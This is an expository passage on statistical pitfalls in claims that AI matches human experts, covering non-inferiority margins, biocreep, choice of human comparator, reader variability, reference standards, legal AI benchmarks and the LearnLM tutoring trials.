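A margin that is reasonable in each study can still allow quality to decline over a series of studies. Schumi and Wittes describe a drug A that clearly beats placebo. Drug B is non-inferior to A at a generous margin and becomes the standard treatment, and then drug C is non-inferior to B at another generous margin. Nobody has compared C with A, and C may be much worse than A, or even worse than placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep, or technocreep when it happens with medical devices.

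With AI the chain would start from human experts. Suppose that experts get 90% of cases right, that the margin is five points, and that each new model faces the one before it, with 4,000 cases on each side. Each model is three points worse than the last:

| Comparison | Success rates | Difference in points (95% interval) | Non-inferior at five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against experts | 87% and 90% | −3 (−4.4 to −1.6) | Yes |
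| Model 2 against model 1 | 84% and 87% | −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Yes |
| Model 3 against model 2 | 81% and 84% | −3 (−4.7 to −1.3) | Yes |
| Model 4 against model 3 | 78% and 81% | −3 (−4.8 to −1.2) | Yes |
| Model 4 against experts | 78% and 90% | −12 (−13.6 to −10.4) | No |

After four successes in a row, the last model makes more than twice as many mistakes as the experts, even though the first was found to match the experts and each later one was found to be non-inferior to the model before it. Even when the estimates look better than these, two successes with a five-point margin establish only that the second model is within about ten points of the experts.

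Schumi and Wittes think the danger is usually smaller than such illustrations suggest, because a new drug's best estimate may be as good as the old drug's or better. The same is true of AI, where each generation of models has tended to outscore the last. The risk is greater when a company replaces a model with a smaller, cheaper one and checks only that it is not much worse for users than the current version. A team in a hurry will run this comparison because human experts are expensive and the current model is already available.

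Axelsson advises choosing the comparator conservatively and always explaining the choice. For AI, the simplest safeguard is to compare each new model directly with the human experts. If that costs too much, a team can set a limit on the total shortfall against the experts and count every loss towards it. In the example above, model 1 has already used three of the five points, so model 2 would have to come within two points of model 1, and it would fail.

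## The human comparator: which experts, under what conditions

Comparing each new model with human experts prevents drift only if the experts are a reliable standard. EMA requires sponsors to have strong evidence that a comparator works in the patients they plan to treat, and a fairly precise estimate of how well it works. EMA also says that sponsors who want to claim relative efficacy should usually choose the best option that current evidence supports. Axelsson illustrates the need for strong evidence with a trial of two experimental therapies. Showing that one is no worse than the other would teach doctors very little, because neither has a track record. Researchers in that position usually do better to run superiority trials until one treatment is well enough established to serve as the comparator.

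People who make claims about AI usually assume that the experts are skilled, which is a mistake for some tasks. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took three real contracts, hid a clause in each that the parties had negotiated, and invented a dispute whose outcome depended on it. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose one of four possible outcomes. Members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, and lawyers and judges 59%. If those figures are right, a legal career adds only four points on this task. An AI that reads contracts no better than the public could then be judged to match lawyers if the test allows a five-point margin.

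### Average, typical or best

An AI that "matches lawyers" might match the average lawyer, the typical lawyer or the best one. Suppose ten lawyers take a test, nine score 80 and one scores 30. The average is 75, so an AI that scores 76 beats the average but scores lower than nine of the ten lawyers. The average is the right comparison for a client who would otherwise get whichever lawyer is free, because it includes the risk of getting the bad one. It isn't relevant to someone who already has a good lawyer.

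When AI is compared with the best of a group of experts, the top score overstates the skill of the person who got it, and it rises with the number of people tested. If 20 lawyers each have a true success rate of 70% and answer 50 questions, luck alone will put the top scorer at about 82%. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

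The choice of human comparator can change the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists rated reviews by three AI models and by expert reviewers for *Nature*-family journals. No model differed significantly from the lowest-rated human reviewer in how often its criticisms were correct, but the gaps between the models and the top-rated human were larger.

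Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the AI with individual experts or with a panel. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right about 94% of the time. An AI that is right 85% of the time would beat each expert but lose to the panel. Real experts tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so real panels gain less. Still, where a panel is standard practice, as with the two radiologists who read each mammogram in European screening, a single expert is too weak a comparator.

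Whether a study compares AI with specialists or generalists limits what it can claim. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, and the doctors in its reader study were not radiologists. That is a sensible choice if such doctors would otherwise read the X-rays, as they often do in emergency departments, but the study can't support a claim that the program matches radiologists.

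In law, the groups can differ in how they decide cases as well as in skill. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) builds on two experiments in which professional judges and then law students decided simulated cases. The students mostly followed precedent, while the judges were influenced by factors outside the law. When researchers gave the same task to a GPT model, it decided like the students, so a claim that it "matched humans" would hold only with students as the comparator. A later experiment by Klerman and Spamann, about which state's law governs a car accident, defined an error as a departure from the law, and judges often paid the law little attention. A model that applies the rules mechanically would outscore judges by that definition. Whether it would be a better judge depends on whether the judges had good reasons to depart from the rules.

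### The same test or the usual working day

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to work under identical conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They also want a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits claims about general intelligence but is far too low a standard for claims about experts. Identical conditions are good for comparing abilities but can be poor for comparing services, because a lawyer who can't telephone the client or a radiologist without a patient's earlier scans is doing a harder job than usual. If a parity claim will affect hiring, both the experts and the AI should have their normal tools and a realistic amount of time.

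EMA's preference for the best available option also means that the comparator must change as practice changes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which organisation-wide use of AI in the legal sector reached roughly 40% in 2026. Lawyers who work without AI are therefore becoming a historical comparator. Comparing AI with them is still useful for judging what it can do alone, but a client who considers hiring a law firm instead of an AI service in 2026 may be considering a lawyer who uses AI.

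Many studies use whoever is available as the human comparator. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human baselines in AI research that found small convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and results without any statement of uncertainty.

### The bar exam and the top tenth

The best-known claim about AI and lawyers changed a great deal when someone examined its comparison group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports a score of 297, well above the 273 that Arizona requires.

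Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI had not explained its calculation, but the figure fit an unofficial chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most February candidates failed the exam the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February candidates.

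Martínez then compared GPT-4 with three other groups. For July candidates, he used a chart. For first-time takers and for those who passed, he estimated the average and spread of scores from official statistics, assumed the scores follow a bell curve, and calculated the share below GPT-4's score.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th percentile | – | – |
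| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez gives the overall figure for people who passed as 48th in one place and 45th in another.)

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row is the right comparison for a claim about lawyers, because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers. Compared with that group, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays, so the essay percentiles could be too high. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez's figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, but the argument against comparing GPT-4 with February candidates doesn't rely on it.

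Even the last row compares GPT-4 with people who have just qualified, on an exam that covers no particular state's law. They took it from memory, while a model trained on a huge body of text is in effect taking it open-book. Today's models are far ahead of GPT-4, but its percentile still shows that readers can't interpret such a number until they know who the model was compared with.

### Experts are a sample too

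A study that compares an AI with five radiologists usually leads to a claim about radiologists in general. The five are then a sample from the profession, just as the scans are a sample of patients, and another five might have done better or worse. Suppose that *R* readers each read the same *N* cases. The uncertainty in their average score is approximately

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{R \times N}$$

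where σ<sub>R</sub> is the spread in true skill between readers, σ<sub>C</sub> is the variation in difficulty between cases, and σ<sub>E</sub> covers everything else, such as one reader's blind spot for one kind of fracture. More cases shrink the second and third terms. They do nothing to the first, because 5,000 scans give a very exact measurement of the same five people.

Suppose readers are right 85% of the time on average, their true success rates have a standard deviation of five points, and all cases are equally difficult. The table shows how far the 95% interval would typically extend on each side of the readers' average. One column treats every reading as independent, and the other allows for differences between readers.

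| Readers | Cases each | Total readings | Ignoring differences between readers | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | ±1.4 points | ±6.5 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | ±0.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 20 | 125 | 2,500 | ±1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | ±0.7 points | ±2.5 points |

With five readers, an AI exactly as good as the average reader would usually fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, however many cases they read. Twenty readers doing the same total amount of reading would give it a good chance of passing. Researchers who ignore the differences between readers get a confidence interval that is too narrow and can declare non-inferiority without enough evidence. This mistake is common. *Docs are ROCs* (2020), an article on summarising human performance in diagnostic studies, notes that intervals for readers' pooled accuracy are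 almost always based on the number of cases and ignore the number of readers, which matters a good deal when there are fewer than ten.

The remedy is a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several readers and the AI read the same cases and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples. Analysts can do this by repeatedly resampling both readers and cases and recalculating the result, or by fitting a statistical model with random effects for readers and cases. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case, so no reader benefits from an easier set. This takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers use a split-plot version in which different readers get different portions of the cases.

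*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) shows how to use a pilot to plan such a study. The study aimed to show that a program for judging the quality of MRI images performs similarly to human readers within a margin. The researchers used the pilot to estimate how the standard error would fall with more readers and more cases, and set a target standard error of 0.0155 for the difference in the proportion of correct answers. Four readers could reach that target by each reading 160 different cases, 640 in total. Four readers can be enough only if they perform similarly, so the pilot has to measure how much they differ.

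Three recent medical studies differ in whether their results extend to new patients, new readers, or both. In the fracture study, three doctors read 116 examinations with and without the program's help. *MSK-LLaVA* states that the analysis resampled examinations but not readers, so the results extend to new patients but apply only to those three doctors. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses a statistical model of five readers to predict how often a fixed AI would agree with a future reader, but the slides came from only five patients, and the model doesn't cover new ones. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a study of clinicians who assessed throat disease with and without AI, allows for variation in both readers and patients. Each of its 32 readers assessed 25 patients drawn at random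 from a pool of 195, and the main model included random effects for readers and for patients. Because the work was spread over many readers, the study needed only 800 pairs of assessments to allow for both.

No statistical formula can correct for recruiting unrepresentative experts. The pathology study has to assume that future readers will resemble the five it recruited in expertise and workflow, and it describes this as an unverified working assumption. It also set no equivalence margin, and it calls small differences "near zero within observed precision" rather than equivalent. Volunteers in AI studies may be unusually keen, skilled or short of work. Drawing names at random from a professional register would be better, though many of the people drawn would decline.

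### When the experts write the answer key

To score anyone, researchers need a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) adds that the standard must not use the new test's own result. In medicine, a biopsy or a year of follow-up can provide the standard. Where no such evidence exists, researchers often ask experts to vote, and sometimes then score the same experts against the outcome of that vote.

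Scoring experts against a majority vote that includes their own answers can create a large bias in their favor. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and all mistakes, including the AI's, are independent. The majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Each expert agrees with it 84% of the time, because their own vote helped decide it. An AI that is also right 80% of the time, but has no vote, agrees with it only 74% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes half as many mistakes as each expert, yet it agrees with the majority only 82% of the time and so appears less accurate than the experts. It would need to be right about 93% of the time to match their 84% agreement.

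Here the bias counts against the AI, but it can favour the AI if developers trained it on the same experts' judgements, because the AI may then repeat their mistakes and be marked correct. It can also favour the AI if the experts saw its answers before voting. The remedy is to have one group of experts set the answers and another take the test, or at least to score each expert against a key that the others made. FDA would ideally have a panel finish constructing the reference standard before anyone collects specimens.

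If researchers can't construct a reference standard, the FDA tells them to report agreement and not to call it accuracy. Two tests can agree well and both be poor, and when they disagree, the new one isn't necessarily wrong.

Arbel and Hoffman found a way around the problem in law. Critics of their earlier work had argued that no experiment could show whether an AI reads a contract correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause that the parties had signed, which gave them an answer key independent of the lawyers and the models. The method works only for terms the parties wrote, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that many disputes concern points on which the parties never agreed.

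### Testing the tests of expert equivalence

Some fields have no independent test, such as a biopsy, to settle the correct answer. Seizures in newborns often have no outward signs, so doctors look for them in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but qualified readers disagree about what they see. Developers therefore ask whether a program agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another, and have devised several tests of this. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, investigated whether these tests could tell experts from non-experts.

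The researchers generated artificial seizure records with a known truth and simulated 30 raters for each of 116 datasets. In each dataset, between 1 and 29 of the raters were experts who followed the truth closely. The others marked too many seizures, marked too few or made haphazard errors. Each rater in turn stood in for the AI, and the other 29 served as the human panel. A good test should pass the experts and fail the rest. The researchers scored each test by the share of verdicts it got right, with more weight on datasets that had more experts. A test that passes every rater scores 0.656.

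| To pass, the AI must | Score |
|---|---|
| Match at least one rater | 0.658 to 0.662 |
| Stay within the range of differences between pairs of raters | 0.658 to 0.690 |
| Match every rater | 0.731 to 0.817 |
| Agree with the majority view about as well as raters agree with one another (overlapping intervals) | 0.842 to 0.884 |
| Match most of the raters | 0.849 to 0.926 |
| Replace each rater in turn without lowering agreement much on average | 0.964 to 0.993 |

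Requiring a match with at least one rater was no better than having no test. One careless rater on the panel is enough to let a careless AI pass, and every extra rater gives it another chance. Developers who say that a program performs "within the range of human experts" may be claiming only that it matched at least one rater. Requiring a match with every rater, however, rejected too many genuine experts.

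The best test works as follows:

1. Measure agreement among the human raters with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. Resample the data many times to see how much kappa varies. The margin is the distance from its average down to the 2.5th percentile.
2. Put the AI in the first rater's place, recalculate kappa and record the change. Do the same for every other rater and average the changes.
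3. Repeat this over the resampled data. The AI passes if the 5th percentile of the average change is above minus the margin.

Kljajic and colleagues then used the new test to evaluate a seizure detector published in 2019 on real recordings from 79 babies, which three experts had marked. An earlier study had reported that the detector was non-inferior to experts by a different criterion. The detector failed the new test by a wide margin, since its lower limit was −0.176 and passing required a limit above −0.077. It even failed "match at least one rater", which almost everyone passed in the simulations. It did pass the test of overlapping intervals, but that test repeats the fallacy of "no significant difference", since a smaller study has wider intervals, which overlap more easily.

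One weakness of the winning test is that its margin comes from the statistical variation in the experts' agreement and has no connection with harm to babies. The margin also narrows as researchers collect more data, so a fixed shortfall that passes in a small study may fail in a large one. The 5th percentile is also more lenient than the 2.5% error rate that drug regulators use. The simulated non-experts were simply inaccurate, unlike a trainee who reads most recordings well but misreads the difficult ones, so real panels may be harder to sort than these results suggest. Non-experts were easier to reject when experts made up more of the panel, so researchers still have to choose the panel with care.

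### AI against practising lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has run the largest public comparisons of legal AI with lawyers. The first, published in February 2025, covered products from four vendors and seven tasks, such as summarising documents and suggesting edits to contracts, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The lawyers were independent practitioners from Cognia Law, an outsourcing company, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The AI products matched or outperformed the lawyers on many tasks. But on research in EDGAR, the database of American company filings, the lawyers scored 70.1% and the only AI product that took part scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

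The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, appeared in October 2025. Law firms wrote 200 questions about American law and model answers to them. One US firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research, who had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. They received the same prompts as the AI products and could not ask follow-up questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

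In Vals AI's benchmark, the lawyers averaged 69%, and the four AI products, including ChatGPT, averaged between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the AI products scored about 80%. A vendor's press release on Business Wire puts the lawyers at 71%. LawNext reported these results under a headline about lawyers in general, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

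The design is good in that the answer key came from elsewhere, the graders were blind, and the lawyers had their ordinary research tools. But the headline scores have no confidence intervals, and the methodology does not give the number of lawyers. As a rough estimate, if the difference between AI and lawyers on a single question has a standard deviation of about 30 points, 200 questions give a confidence interval of about four points on each side. A nine-point lead would be well outside that margin, and a five-point lead only just outside it. Small leads can mean little, as in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which compares AI models with one another on 413 legal questions and finds a significant difference in only two of the twelve pairs of neighbours in its rankings.

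The uncertainty about lawyers is harder to reduce because they all came from one firm, so the data can't be used to estimate how much firms differ. If another firm's lawyers had scored 76%, the AI products would have no lead over them. The result supports the claim that these products did better than that firm's lawyers on questions of this type. It makes a wider claim plausible but doesn't establish it.

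Vals AI also reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points on the rest. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the totals show a lead of five to nine, so at least one of the figures must have been calculated on a different basis. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI suggests that they lost marks on the others because they wrote shorter answers that left out parts of the model answer, though a client might have preferred some of those shorter answers.

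Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the published AI scores may be skewed toward products that did well. LexisNexis withdrew from the first study, saying the timing did not suit it. Vals AI also discloses a customer relationship with at least one participating vendor.

In Arbel and Hoffman's contract study, six newer models averaged 88% on the hidden clauses, ranging from 70% to 100%, while the lawyers and judges averaged 59%. The 48 lawyers and judges were a convenience sample, mostly reached through law schools' alumni, with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Their average might be off by about ten points, which is far too little to close the gap. The study's weakness is that it compared them with the models on only three disputes. In one, about a surplus of plastic bottles, the models only matched members of the public and law students, and they beat the lawyers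 because the lawyers did worse than the public. The models were also accurate across subject areas on 119 further contracts, but the study had no lawyers' answers to compare on those.

Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a test in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then compared anonymous answers from AI and from one another. They preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time, and the AI performed about as well as the best professor. The nearly 3,000 comparisons involve only 16 people and 40 questions, and the same 16 people were both competitors and judges. Their preferences also don't directly measure whether the answers were correct. The study is good evidence about answering students' questions but weak evidence about practising law.

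At the other extreme, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compares several models with one human expert on drafting a complaint about an insect in a restaurant drink. It concludes that human drafters are still better at complex work. One drafter and one complaint can't support that conclusion or its opposite.

### Lawyers with AI, and benchmarks without lawyers

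Trials of AI assistance in legal work compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show whether the AI alone matches a lawyer. An assistant can be worse than a lawyer at the whole task and still help by catching a missed date. News reports often confuse helping lawyers with matching them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing requests for court rulings against debtors who had not responded to a lawsuit. Earlier trials that it summarises, one with 59 law students and another with 206, found large time savings and little change in quality. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students. Most participants in these trials were students, whom AI may help more or less than it would help an experienced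 lawyer.

Many of the newest legal benchmarks have no human comparator. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark of 1,251 simulated legal matters, each with a list of criteria that the work must meet. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of matters on which AI met every criterion rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October, and that no model completed any matter in full on another benchmark, LegalReasonBench. *Parthenon Law* (2026) points out that no human lawyers have attempted Harvey's matters under controlled conditions, so the Harvey figures don't show that AI falls short of lawyers. The paper's own AI system met 90.2% of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 150 matters, or 12%. Human lawyers would also score low on this measure. A careful lawyer who met each criterion 98% of the time, independently, would fully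 complete only 36% of matters with 50 criteria.

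## Assay sensitivity: whether the study could have found a difference

Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect a real difference. If a study would have produced a tie whatever the AI did, the tie is not evidence of parity, even with the right experts and a defensible margin. Similarly, a kitchen scale that shows only whole kilograms gives the same reading for one apple and two, but this doesn't show that they weigh the same.

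Suppose that researchers compare pupils who had an AI tutor with pupils who had a human tutor, and find similar test scores. The step from there to parity is weaker than it looks:

1. The scores would be similar if both tutors helped by about the same amount.
2. They would also be similar if neither tutor helped in this study, perhaps because the pupils already knew the topic or skipped the sessions.
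3. They would also be similar if the human tutor taught more but the test could not register it, perhaps because nearly everyone got full marks.
4. A study with only these two groups can produce the same data in all three situations.
5. Similar scores therefore support parity only if the researchers have separate evidence that the human tutors helped these pupils and that the test registered the help.

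With invented average scores, the three situations look like this:

| Situation | No tutor | Human tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tutors help | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither tutor helps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The test is too easy | 95 | 95 | 95 |

A two-group study has no "No tutor" column. Adding it would let researchers tell the top row from the other two. They still couldn't tell a useless tutor from a useless test, but the parity claim fails in either case.

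A claim of superiority doesn't need this extra evidence, because if the AI's pupils clearly score higher, the study was evidently able to detect a difference.

### Adding a third group

The usual remedy is a three-arm trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to the new option, the established one, or a placebo or minimal-help group. EMA regards this as the best design scientifically. If the established option beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the researchers have direct evidence of assay sensitivity. They can then compare the new option with the placebo, to see whether it works at all, and with the established option, to see whether it comes close enough. They also measure the established option's effect in the same trial, so M1 no longer depends on the constancy assumption.

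Drug companies often can't ethically add a third group that gets a placebo, but EMA thinks one may be justifiable when the disease is short-lived or slow to progress and a limited time without treatment does no lasting harm. EMA also says a third group may be necessary when the established treatment's effect varies so much between trials that nobody could justify a margin.

Tutoring fits that last description. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average gain from tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but also describes persistent problems with staffing and consistency when school districts expand them. The effects of AI tutors vary too. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. The first found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils, and the second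 found that an AI assistant lowered college students' grades.

The ethical objection to giving some participants inferior help is much weaker for most AI studies than for drug trials. Few pupils have a personal tutor, so a pupil who gets written hints loses nothing that school would otherwise have provided. In diagnosis and law, researchers can often use old scans or expired contracts, where a bad answer harms nobody.

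### When there are only two groups

When a trial has no placebo group, EMA expects the sponsor to argue for assay sensitivity from earlier trials of the established drug, and to put the plan for doing so in the protocol. The sponsor has to compare its trial with the earlier ones on how well patients on that drug did, how much their results varied, the mix of patients, the departures from protocol and the amount of missing data. If the drug performs differently from what the sponsor assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate. This comparison matters most when the confidence interval ends close to the margin, as it did in the MASAI screening trial.

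A two-group tutoring study could do the same. The researchers would find earlier trials in which human tutors beat no tutoring, and check that their own human-tutored pupils started from a similar level, attended as many sessions and improved by as much. In many fields this isn't possible, because nobody has compared the experts with anything. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, EMA recommends against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group, and says that the only feasible option may be to show that the new treatment is better than the old one. By that rule, an AI developer in a field with no evidence about what experts add would have to show that its system outperforms them.

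### Hints, tutors and LearnLM

One trial of AI tutoring did include a minimal-help group. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the seven-week trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model that Google trained further for teaching, and Eedi runs a maths platform that many British secondary schools use in lessons.

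The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponded to a misconception. When a student missed the first question in a unit, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint about their misconception, and the other 74 to a text chat with a tutor. Each time one of those 74 students needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The same 17 experienced teachers tutored alone and supervised the model. In supervised sessions the model drafted every message, and the teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The student's screen looked the same in both kinds of session.

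After the help, the student tried the same question again. A student who got it wrong had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The researchers also recorded whether the student answered the first question of the next unit correctly, which they considered their best test of lasting learning.

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI | Human minus hint, in points | AI minus human, in points |
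|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +25.8 (+22.6 to +28.9) | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +8.1 (+5.6 to +10.3) | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +4.6 (−0.7 to +9.7) | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside them, given the researchers' model. The differences come from the model, so they can be a tenth of a point away from those calculated from the rounded rates.

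On the second try at the same question, human tutors beat hints by about 26 points, so the measure could separate good help from weak help. M1 is the lower end of the interval for that difference, 22.6 points, so a margin of half M1 would be 11.3 points. The interval for AI minus human goes no lower than −1.7, so the supervised AI would pass at any sensible margin. On the middle measure, half of M1 is 2.8 points, and the supervised AI would pass by 0.3 points.

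On the next topic, the human tutors' gain was only 4.6 points, and its interval reaches below zero. The trial therefore gives no firm M1 for this outcome, so it can't support a defensible margin for claiming that the AI matches human tutors there. If "no significant difference" were enough to show a match, the pre-written hints would also have matched the expert tutors.

The supervised AI did beat hints on the next topic by 10.1 points (interval 4.6 to 15.4), so the measure can register a difference of that size. The human tutors' effect on new topics remains uncertain. It may be small, or the trial may have had too few sessions to measure it. If human tutors' true gain over hints is 4.6 points, a trial would need about 2,400 sessions per group for a 90% chance of showing that the gain is above zero. This trial had 376 with human tutors. Showing non-inferiority with a margin of half that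 gain would take about 9,500 sessions per group, assuming the AI is exactly as good as the tutors.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because they treat every session as independent when the human and AI sessions all came from the same 74 students. The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier performance but describe no other allowance for repeated sessions with the same student, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

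M1 is firmest for whether a student gets the right answer on a question the tutor is helping with. This is also the least interesting measure, because a tutor can steer a student to the right answer without teaching much. An independent question a week later would be a better test of learning, but the effect of tutoring would probably be smaller and harder to detect. In another experiment by Oreopoulos and Low, AI help improved accuracy on the next question but had small, imprecisely estimated effects on a short test a week later.

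### What guessing does to a score

Students can guess on multiple-choice questions, and this hides part of any difference between two kinds of help. Suppose that a share *k* of students understand the topic and always answer correctly, and the rest succeed by guessing with probability *g*. The success rate is then

$$S = g + (1 - g)\,k$$

so a difference in understanding shrinks by the factor 1 − *g* before it reaches the score.

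On the middle measure in the LearnLM trial, *g* is two-thirds. A student who understood nothing but ruled out each wrong answer would have a one-in-three chance on the second try, then one in four and one in three on the two tries at the new question. The chance of failing all three is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3, or one-third. Any difference in understanding appears at a third of its true size, so a five-point margin on this score would allow a fifteen-point shortfall in the share of students who understand. On the next-topic question, where a guess succeeds one time in four, the difference shrinks by only a quarter.

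Scores on the middle measure are also so close to the maximum that better help can barely raise them (a ceiling effect). Human tutors brought 94.9% of students to a correct answer, and hints brought 86.8%. If a research team had chosen an eleven-point margin without looking at the hint group, the hints would have passed as non-inferior to the tutors.

### A supervisor who fixes the mistakes

Supervision protected the students, but it also made the AI group resemble the human group. If LearnLM had drafted only nonsense, the supervising teachers would have rewritten every message, and the students would have received ordinary human tutoring. The students' results could not have revealed the model's failure, whatever the margin or sample size.

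The evidence about the model itself comes from the teachers' edits. Teachers accepted 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, which suggests that most of its drafts were competent. They most often edited to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had found the answer and wanted to move on. No student in the trial had an AI tutor without a teacher, so the edits don't show how students would have fared with the model alone, although according to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

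Two other features of the design probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Several teachers said they picked up new ways of questioning students from LearnLM's drafts, which they could use in their unassisted sessions the same day. The researchers mention that this might dampen the measured difference. The students in the tutoring group also had both kinds of session, so what they learned in one could help them after the other. A narrower gap would understate the AI's advantage if it was better than the teachers, and would help hide its shortfall if it was worse.

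When Eedi announced the trial, it said in the headline that human-in-the-loop AI tutoring "outperforms" human-only support. The trial gives a 93.6% probability that supervised AI is better on the next-topic measure, which is promising but below the 97.5% that would correspond to the usual standard for superiority. Eedi was more careful when it announced the next trial, calling the first trial's findings "signposts, not conclusions".

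### The larger follow-up

The second trial fixes several of these problems. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study, again with Google DeepMind, of 1,525 students in three year groups at ten British schools. It has four groups:

- Students in the first get Eedi's standard static content, such as practice questions and recorded videos.
- Students in the second get a supervised AI tutor that receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
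- Students in the third get the same supervised AI tutor with added information about their past work.
- Students in the fourth get a human tutor without AI.

The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardised test that adapts its difficulty to the student and so should be less prone to ceiling effects. Each student stays in one group, so sessions of one kind can't affect results for another. The teachers still rotate between groups from day to day, and a human still approves every AI message.

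The registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), planned for 1,200 students, with 375 in each AI group and 225 in each of the others. Its power calculation prioritizes the comparison between the two AI groups, with a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations and a 99.2% chance of detecting 0.2. This suits Eedi's question about whether information on a student's history improves AI tutoring. But a parity claim depends on comparing human tutors with static content and AI with human tutors, and both comparisons involve the smaller groups.

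If Eedi kept the planned proportions with 1,525 students, and if baseline scores explain half of the variation, as assumed in the registration, the interval for AI against human tutors should extend about 0.10 standard deviations on each side. The interval for human tutors against static content should extend about 0.12. If human tutors add only 0.1 standard deviations over static content, the interval for that comparison will include zero, and there will again be no firm M1. If they add 0.3, the average for tutoring programmes, M1 will be about 0.18. With half of that, 0.09, as the margin, an AI tutor exactly as good as the human tutors would pass about four times in ten. So the trial may well show that supervised AI beats static content, but it would need some luck to show that it matches human tutors.

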